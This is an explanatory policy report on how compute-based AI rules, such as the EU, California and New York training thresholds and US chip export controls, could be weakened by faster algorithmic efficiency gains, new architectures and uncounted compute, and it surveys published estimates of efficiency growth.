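# Anticipating technical shifts that would undermine compute-based AI safety rules

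## What AI safety rules assume about computing power

Compute-based AI rules are laws and trade restrictions that use computing power to decide which AI models and developers governments should watch or hold back. The European Union, California and New York attach safety duties to models whose training takes more than a set amount of arithmetic. The United States also restricts exports of the chips that do this arithmetic. All of these rules rely on the observation that the most capable AI models have so far needed enormous amounts of computing power, which is expensive and hard to hide.

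Training a dangerous AI model may not always require large amounts of computing power. Researchers might find a way to train equally capable models with much less of it, or they might build capable AI on a different design. A developer could then produce a dangerous model without crossing any legal limit or buying many restricted chips. Whether anyone could foresee such a change in time to rewrite the rules depends first on what the rules assume.

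### Training compute and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format most AI training uses. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

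Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in American state law, would therefore take 10,000 of these chips about a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about four every year since 2010.

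There is no agreed standard for which stages of training count toward a model's compute total. Developers first train a model on a large body of general data (pre-training), then refine it in smaller, targeted rounds such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the evidence linking compute to performance concerns that stage and fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total. European and American lawmakers chose to count the later rounds as well. Even then, the total can understate a model's improvement, because refinements after pre-training can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and a refinement with that effect might add only 1% to the FLOP count.

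### Why regulators chose compute

The scientific case for compute-based rules rests on scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes on data it has not seen before. Errors fall smoothly as compute increases, with data and parameters increasing to match. The relationship between fewer errors and particular skills is much less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. A regulator can therefore use compute to rank models by likely ability, but not to determine what a particular model can do.

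The practical case for using compute is stronger. Compute is fairly easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts from the chips and time it plans to use. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a high limit leaves universities and small firms alone. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so a government can reach much of the market through a handful of companies.

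A model's capabilities and number of users are better measures of danger than training compute, but they are available later. Testers can examine capabilities only once the model exists, and nobody knows the number of users before release. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which duties apply) as an initial filter. Under their proposal, crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which precautions the developer must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that California's governor convened, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

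### Thresholds in law as of December 2026

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the major regimes. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of compute rules, lists this threshold as in force.

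The United States set the first such threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of adversarial safety tests and report how they protected the models' parameters from theft. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. The 10^26 figure has since reappeared in state law.

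California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold. The law took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it at release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of these models.

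The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the 10^26 definition and the revenue test. It has a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed the amended version in March 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the portal where large developers can register opened on 10 November. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*. Illinois also has a law, which starts in 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating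 the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

A company that trained a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations under the California or New York definitions, however large its revenue. California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

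### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict the supply of hardware rather than regulating particular training runs. The modern series began with a rule on advanced computing chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates that rule to 7 October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting China-headquartered companies' access to the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier AI for military and civilian ends. The controls serve national advantage more than safety, but they still assume that anyone without the chips will lack the capability.

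Policy has both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for exporting chips on the level of Nvidia's H200 to China, so that officials review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance" (TPP), an official rating of arithmetic speed, and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. One stated aim of these conditions was to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

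In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop them from getting round the existing restrictions like this. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. That is roughly 570 chips at January's ceiling of 21,000 TPP each. The rule also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

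The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The rescinded parts included an export classification for the parameters of finished AI models, so the policy now relies even more on controlling hardware.

### The assumptions and what would falsify them

The design of these rules implies at least five assumptions about technology, though no statute states them. Each could be disproved by a specific observation.

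1. Capability tracks training compute. Thresholds need this only as a rough ranking, in which models above the line are on the whole more capable than models below it. The assumption fails if models far below 10^25 FLOP repeatedly match the strongest models of the same date on tests of dangerous capabilities.

2. Frontier training needs large, visible clusters. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. The falsifying case would be a leading model that came out of a cluster too small for chip suppliers, cloud companies or governments to notice, or out of ordinary hardware scattered over many sites. American officials have already guarded against the simplest version of this: the November rule adds up the chips in linked data centres as if they stood in one building.

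3. Restricting chips restricts capability. Evidence against it would be a developer that kept level with the frontier over several generations of models while confined to fewer or weaker chips, with no help from smuggled or rented ones. The last condition is essential. Smuggling shows that enforcement leaks, and if anything it suggests that the smugglers think the chips are worth having.

4. Others reach a frontier capability only after a useful delay. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the reason for caring about the delay: it lets people study a new capability, and build defences where necessary, before it spreads. A delay is useful if it lasts longer than that work takes. The assumption is false if followers reproduce a dangerous capability while evaluators are still testing the original or defenders are still repairing the systems it threatens.

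5. Change is gradual enough for rules to be updated. Heim and Koessler expect the relationship between compute and risk to drift, though they go no further than writing that the shift "might occur gradually rather than abruptly". It would be abrupt in the relevant sense if the compute behind a dangerous capability fell from well above a threshold to well below it before lawmakers could respond. California and New York have scheduled yearly reviews, but a review only produces recommendations. New York needed about eighteen months to get from a passed bill to a law in force.

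These assumptions are linked. If capability depended less on training compute, developers would need fewer chips, so clusters would be easier to hide and export controls would be less effective. The delay before others catch up can also shrink sharply without any progress in efficiency, if a thief copies a model's parameters or a rival uses distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

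Some researchers think training compute has already stopped being a reliable guide to capability. Ansari calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", mainly because developers now get better answers by using more compute when a model is in use (inference scaling) and by connecting models to tools. In Ansari's example, which is illustrative rather than measured, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that works longer on each answer. But the law doesn't require training compute to determine capability exactly. A threshold used as a filter can tolerate many exceptions as long as models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Still, the thresholds that Ansari surveys attach no duty to compute at the point of use, whereas export controls restrict chips whatever their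 owner does with them.

### Gradual gains, breakthroughs and new architectures

Algorithmic efficiency has improved for years, so a given capability takes less and less training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that, for both image classifiers and language models, better algorithms have been equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Steady gains make a fixed threshold less effective over time, but a regulator can predict their pace and plan for it.

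An efficiency breakthrough is a sudden gain well above the usual yearly rate. It leaves the legal compute threshold too high, even though the models may be of a familiar type and FLOP may still be a sensible measure. Lowering the threshold would be the obvious fix if officials learned of the breakthrough in time and the new threshold did not cover hundreds of small developers.

An architectural change replaces the design of the model itself, and its consequences are harder to state in advance. Heim and Koessler tie compute to capability only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so a new architecture needs new measurements. Those might show that compute matters as much as before, or more, or that something else has become the scarce ingredient. In that last case, adjusting the FLOP figure would not help, and lawmakers would need a different metric. American statutes already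 cover one very small change of this sort, a possible move to another number format in AI training, by counting integer as well as floating-point operations. For regulation, a new architecture is a paradigm shift only if it makes an assumption behind the current rules false.

### Strategic technological surprise

The worst outcome is a strategic technological surprise. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines this as a development relating to technology that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates "core planning assumptions", alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The five assumptions above are planning assumptions of this type. One of the paper's examples is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose AI overturned the American belief that China could not produce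 globally competitive AI at scale.

The definition requires the surprised party to be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area, so a development can count even if specialists foresaw it and said so. Officials may have heard the warning too early, thought the event improbable, or been busy with something more urgent. The technology also does not have to be new. Langan Riekhof and Lin include surprises of timing, such as the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which came years before American intelligence expected it, and surprises of diffusion, in which a known technology spreads faster than institutions can adapt. An efficiency breakthrough could be either kind. Everyone expects training to get cheaper, but policymakers could still be surprised by how soon that happens and for whom.

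Langan Riekhof and Lin count a surprise as strategic only if it warrants a major response, so they accept that the label is "somewhat discretionary" and depends partly on how policymakers react. This makes it harder to test forecasts against the definition, since a collapse in training costs might never qualify if governments ignored it. The invalidated assumption is a more reliable test, because an outside observer can check it whatever governments do.

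Langan Riekhof and Lin also think that a new technology is now less likely to surprise anyone simply by emerging, because people innovate so openly and so much information circulates. They think unplanned uses and slow systemic effects may be the greater risk. This is plausible for technology in general but less reassuring about AI training methods, because a company that finds a much cheaper one has good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

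## How a jump in efficiency would weaken those rules

How quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective depends mainly on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves each year, and a short formula converts that rate into dates.

### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Researchers combine computing power and efficiency in a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over some earlier method. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 10^26 FLOP by last year's standard, and the model should be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP a year ago. The efficiency gain can come from better data as well as better algorithms.

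The same relationship gives the falling cost of a fixed capability. Suppose a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves g-fold every year. After t years it needs:

C / g^t FLOP

The table shows how long it would take for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today (the threshold in the California and New York laws) to need only 10^25 FLOP (the European threshold). It also shows how many years of ordinary progress would match a one-off breakthrough that improved efficiency 30-fold.

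| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years | Ordinary progress equal to a 30-fold breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 12 months | 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 | 10 months |

The lowest rate is a common estimate for language models up to 2023, the middle one is the best guess in Epoch AI's article, and the highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. At g = 3, a legislature that took eighteen months, as New York did, could lower a threshold before the compute needed for the capability fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but at g = 10 it would be six months late.

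A 30-fold breakthrough would immediately cut the requirement from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. At g = 3, ordinary progress would take three years to do the same, and regulators could watch it happen. The breakthrough makes less difference if ordinary progress is already very fast, but then a fixed threshold does not last long anyway.

Falling hardware prices also make a fixed capability cheaper to develop, but they do not reduce the number of operations it requires. They therefore bring more developers over a FLOP threshold, where the law covers them, while better algorithms let the capability drop below it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. Combined with g = 3, this would cut the dollar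 cost of a fixed capability roughly 4.2-fold a year.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less investment over time. The performance effect means that a given investment buys more performance, which helps the biggest spenders too.

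They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an actor with very little compute, such as an academic group, who all want the same "Capability X". In a hypothetical case, the three can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP respectively, the capability needs 10^26, and g is 3. The large investor has it now, the company gets it in 2.1 years and the academics in 6.3 years. By then the large investor's unchanged budget is equivalent to 10^29 FLOP today, so it has moved on to capabilities that the others lack. A 30-fold breakthrough open to everyone would give the company the capability immediately and shorten the academics' wait to 3.2 years. It would also make the large investor's next model much stronger.

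A compute threshold would therefore still catch most dangerous capabilities when they first appear, but miss later models that reach the same capabilities with less compute. Those later models matter less where the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that such defence works everywhere. In biology, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to develop. The danger then depends on the absolute level of capability, so a regulator who wants to keep covering it has to lower the threshold g-fold every year and supervise a growing number of developers.

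The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is hardly more useful. If some dangerous task has a similar ceiling, everyone who reaches it is about equally dangerous, even if the leaders are far ahead in other respects.

This simple model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets new methods at the same time. In practice, leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A breakthrough inside a leading company could therefore increase its advantage at first and reach others only through leaks, departing staff or independent discovery. The delay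 would give regulators some time, if they knew about the breakthrough.

Some risks never depended on large training runs. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. They add that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon.

### Gains that grow with scale

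The formula above also assumes that an improvement helps large and small training runs equally. Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let this gain vary with the amount of training compute. Their experiments and extrapolations suggest that most past progress in language models came from scale-dependent improvements, whose gain grows with the size of the run.

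A method that helps large runs more than small ones would leave small developers further behind. Suppose a new method doubles the effective compute of a 10^22 FLOP run, and the gain grows by a factor of about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run would then gain about 50-fold. The large developer would go from having 10,000 times the small developer's effective compute to having about 250,000 times as much. At g = 3, the small developer would gain the equivalent of about eight months of ordinary progress, and the large one three and a half years.

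Scale dependence protects a threshold much better against hobbyists and university groups, who start far below it, than against well-funded companies. In the same example, a developer just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP gains about 22-fold in efficiency, enough to surpass a capability level that used to need 10^26 FLOP.

Scale-dependent improvements also make past efficiency trends misleading. If developers adopt one such method and then keep enlarging their training runs, each new model looks more efficient relative to the old method, even if nobody invents anything else. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability may have stopped falling. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that a fixed cap on training compute would last longer than the usual rate of threefold efficiency gains per year implies.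 By its rough estimate, efficiency doubled every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, and every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically. If the slower rate also held at 10^26 FLOP, which is far outside the evidence, the compute needed for a fixed capability would take 43 months to fall tenfold, instead of the 25 months implied by the threefold rate.

Forethought applies this to two policy proposals. The first, an international agreement, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban some research into algorithms, partly because its drafters expected efficiency to triple every year. With slower erosion of the cap, the ban is less necessary. The second proposal would let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought thinks slowing that progress would be harder than it sounds, because larger runs make good methods easier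 to notice. Its example is the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly outperform an LSTM.

### Arguments about a sudden low-compute paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who researches the safety of brain-like AI, predicts a much sharper break. He expects a future paradigm to reach human-level intelligence using about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He estimates that this would take 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. Models in 2022 therefore used less than that, which puts Byrnes's figure at around 10^22 FLOP or less.

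The main evidence is the human brain. Byrnes regards its outer layer, the cortex, as a fairly uniform learning algorithm whose design must be simple enough to fit in a small genome. The algorithm changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that current language models lack, and that their developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

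If this is right, compute thresholds and chip controls would do very little. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors could train such a system, and that knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only marginally. There would also be little warning. Byrnes thinks the new paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

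The brain is good evidence that general intelligence does not require a data centre, but weak evidence about when anyone will work out how to copy it. Estimates of the compute involved also vary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1* puts a human lifetime's computation at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about thirty times Byrnes's implied figure, and estimates that it would cost about $200,000. Even this higher compute estimate is far below every legal threshold. At the same price per FLOP, 10^22 FLOP would cost less than $7,000, so a threshold low enough to catch Byrnes's system would cover almost anyone doing serious machine learning.

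Past breakthroughs in language models look different from the one Byrnes expects. Gundlach and colleagues do find that progress came in bursts, with small refinements between rare changes of architecture. But the largest of those changes, from LSTMs to Transformers, made additional compute more valuable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly notes that the most effective innovations in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that several newer architectures have only matched the Transformer, which might mean that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scaling. A third replies that the bottleneck could come from the current approach as a whole, so a different approach might avoid it.

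Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned Transformer. Byrnes takes this to suggest that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any given method, so a new paradigm would also reach its full strength quickly. Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong evidence, and it applies only after somebody has found the new paradigm.

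Another obstacle is that researchers need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a scale-dependent improvement can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test, so a group without much compute could discard the right idea. This obstacle would mostly disappear under Byrnes's paradigm, though, because a full-sized experiment would need little compute. It therefore makes a low-compute route to powerful AI less likely only if the important ideas have to be tested at large scale, which is the point in dispute.

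Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields, but argues that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered because simple ideas can take a long time to find. Byrnes points to the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and to the many proofs that look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find. AI might also discover the new paradigm itself, though Byrnes doubts this and expects language models to help with the search only in the way other research software does. Epoch AI's newsletter gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would produce a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year, which would reduce the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP capability to 10^21 FLOP.

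Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years can be expected to last about n more, which implies a 25% chance of replacement within n/3 years. The Transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three to five years. The calculation uses very little evidence and doesn't estimate how much compute the next paradigm would need.

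The post predicts that the leading companies will apply any new paradigm at the scale they have already built. Historical experience with efficiency supports this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares AI to coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient use led to higher total consumption, a pattern known as the Jevons paradox. If AI follows this pattern, a breakthrough would lead the largest developers to spend more on compute, and they would stay above the thresholds. But smaller developers could still reach dangerous capabilities that once required compute above the thresholds while staying below them.

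Overall, the evidence suggests that the next big change is more likely to make large training runs more useful than to make them unnecessary. But nearly all of it comes from one family of methods, so it cannot rule out a different family that needs much less compute.

### Routes around a training-compute count

A capable model can also fall below a threshold without any breakthrough, because the count leaves out some of the compute used to produce it. One example is distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and current rules typically count only the student's training.

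Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained, so it spreads a capability without extending the frontier. A regulator can still supervise the teacher, but distillation shortens the delay before others catch up. That delay disappears if the developer publishes the teacher's parameters.

Other inputs are also easy to miss. Developers use existing models to write training data, and they train separate reward models to grade a new model's answers. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not, and the compute used for reward models generally goes uncounted. A FLOP used to train a model to reason can also improve it far more than another FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI and the DeepMind researchers doubt that updating the threshold would be enough, because regulators do not know how much each of these inputs contributes. They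 still consider compute useful as an initial filter.

Inference scaling lets a model reason for longer or produce many answers from which the system picks the best. A developer could keep training compute below a threshold and use inference scaling to make up some of the lost performance. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal improvement multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Someone who needs a few very good answers can afford this more easily than a company serving millions of users. Tools such as web search and coding environments improve results further without adding to training compute.

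Decentralised training spreads one training run over several sites or cloud providers. The number of operations does not fall, so the developer has the same legal duties, but violations are harder to detect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari notes that the thresholds in the EU and in Biden's order relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy where the cloud provider cooperates, but it is less accurate when the work is split between providers, because each may see only what looks like an ordinary mid-sized customer.

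## Measurements of how fast AI training becomes more efficient

Published estimates of g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, range from about 1.6 to 60 for language models. Some of that spread is statistical noise. Much of the rest is because researchers use the same name for different quantities, including the average pace of the whole field, the pace at which the cheapest models improve, and the falling cost of using a model rather than training it.

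### Two ways to estimate efficiency from released models

Most estimates come from records of released models. For each model, a researcher needs to know how much compute the training took, how well the model performs and when it came out. Companies often don't disclose the compute figure. Performance is also hard to compare over long periods, because new models soon score close to the maximum on any one benchmark (a standard test).

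In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these points gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. This requires very few assumptions about how compute produces capability, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that efficiency improves about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year.

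The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. In its simplest form the model is:

performance = a + b × log(C × g^t)

Here C is training compute and t is the number of years since the start of the data. The researcher finds the values of a, b and g that best fit the data, so g includes any improvement over time that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

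A statistical fit makes better use of scarce data, but its assumptions can be wrong. The formula above assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Ho made that assumption in an earlier study but now calls it clearly false. He credits the researcher Parker Whitfill with showing that it could make the estimate much too high or too low. The formula also does not account for scale-dependent improvements.

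### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Ho's later reanalysis with updated data again gave a central estimate of about 3-fold a year, but with a wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. The original study covers only pre-training and its data end in 2023, so it is better evidence about the past than about current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2- to 6-fold a year.

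*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates a gain of about 3-fold a year, but in the efficiency of running models. It found that between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models offering the best value. The 3-fold estimate covers only models whose parameters are public, since competition should hold their prices close to cost, and it excludes the effect of falling hardware prices.

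*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools this result with the pre-training estimate, partly because the two agree. The agreement may be a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes the falling cost of use mainly to distillation from ever better large models. A trend driven mainly by distillation would give a regulator little information about how much compute it takes to train a capable model from scratch.

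MIRI estimates that training efficiency improved 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It used the line method, with Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The slopes of the lines for different index levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. A subjectively weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. After considering other research, MIRI settled on an expectation of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

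MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers find ways to reach an already achieved level of capability with less compute. Catch-up progress could be much faster than the rate at which better methods advance the frontier, because developers who are catching up can train on the leading model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable.

One critic objected that the high figures depended on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Measuring from inefficient models makes later progress look faster. When MIRI's analyst excluded the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause of the high figures, but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.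 Even so, the two sides made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026, with MIRI expecting the compute needed for one particular score to fall 20-fold and the critic expecting about 13-fold. Both also acknowledged that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models use more compute when answering, which measurements of training compute leave out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem of short-lived benchmarks by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. It treats each score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The estimate of g still depended heavily on the method. The main approach gave 6-fold a year, a different statistical fit gave 20-fold,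 and the line method gave about 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

Ho's best guess in February 2026, after reviewing all these studies, was that training efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The estimate includes gains from post-training, although Ho notes that there is too little public data to measure those properly and that Ho's own estimate might change from day to day. As a check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of training compute and performs far better on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies growth of only 2- to 5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives only the full range of 3- to 60-fold.

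A single dataset can produce almost that entire range. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field cut compute needs 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. The least compute used to reach a fairly low score on a knowledge benchmark fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. A model first reached that score in January 2023, so these falls took at most about 26 months and amount to at least 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The low estimates describe typical models, and the high ones describe the most efficient models anyone has released. The high estimates are more relevant to a compute threshold, because it fails when one dangerous model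 gets under it, but they are also the noisiest.

### What controlled experiments show

Another way to measure progress is to train models with old and new methods and compare them. Gundlach and colleagues did this for methods introduced between 2012 and 2023. In a November 2026 revision of their paper, they lowered their estimate of the total gain over that period from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold.

They began with ablations, swapping older versions of components, one at a time, into a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the differences were small. A newer way of representing word order improved efficiency by 44%, a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 17%, and newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning by less than 5%. The largest gain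 from a change in architecture, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals at a stable size.

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. Based on the separate results, reverting four components at once should have made a model 3.55 times less efficient, but it became only 1.33 times less efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts were designed for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. Combining the gains reported in separate papers is likely to overestimate progress for the same reason.

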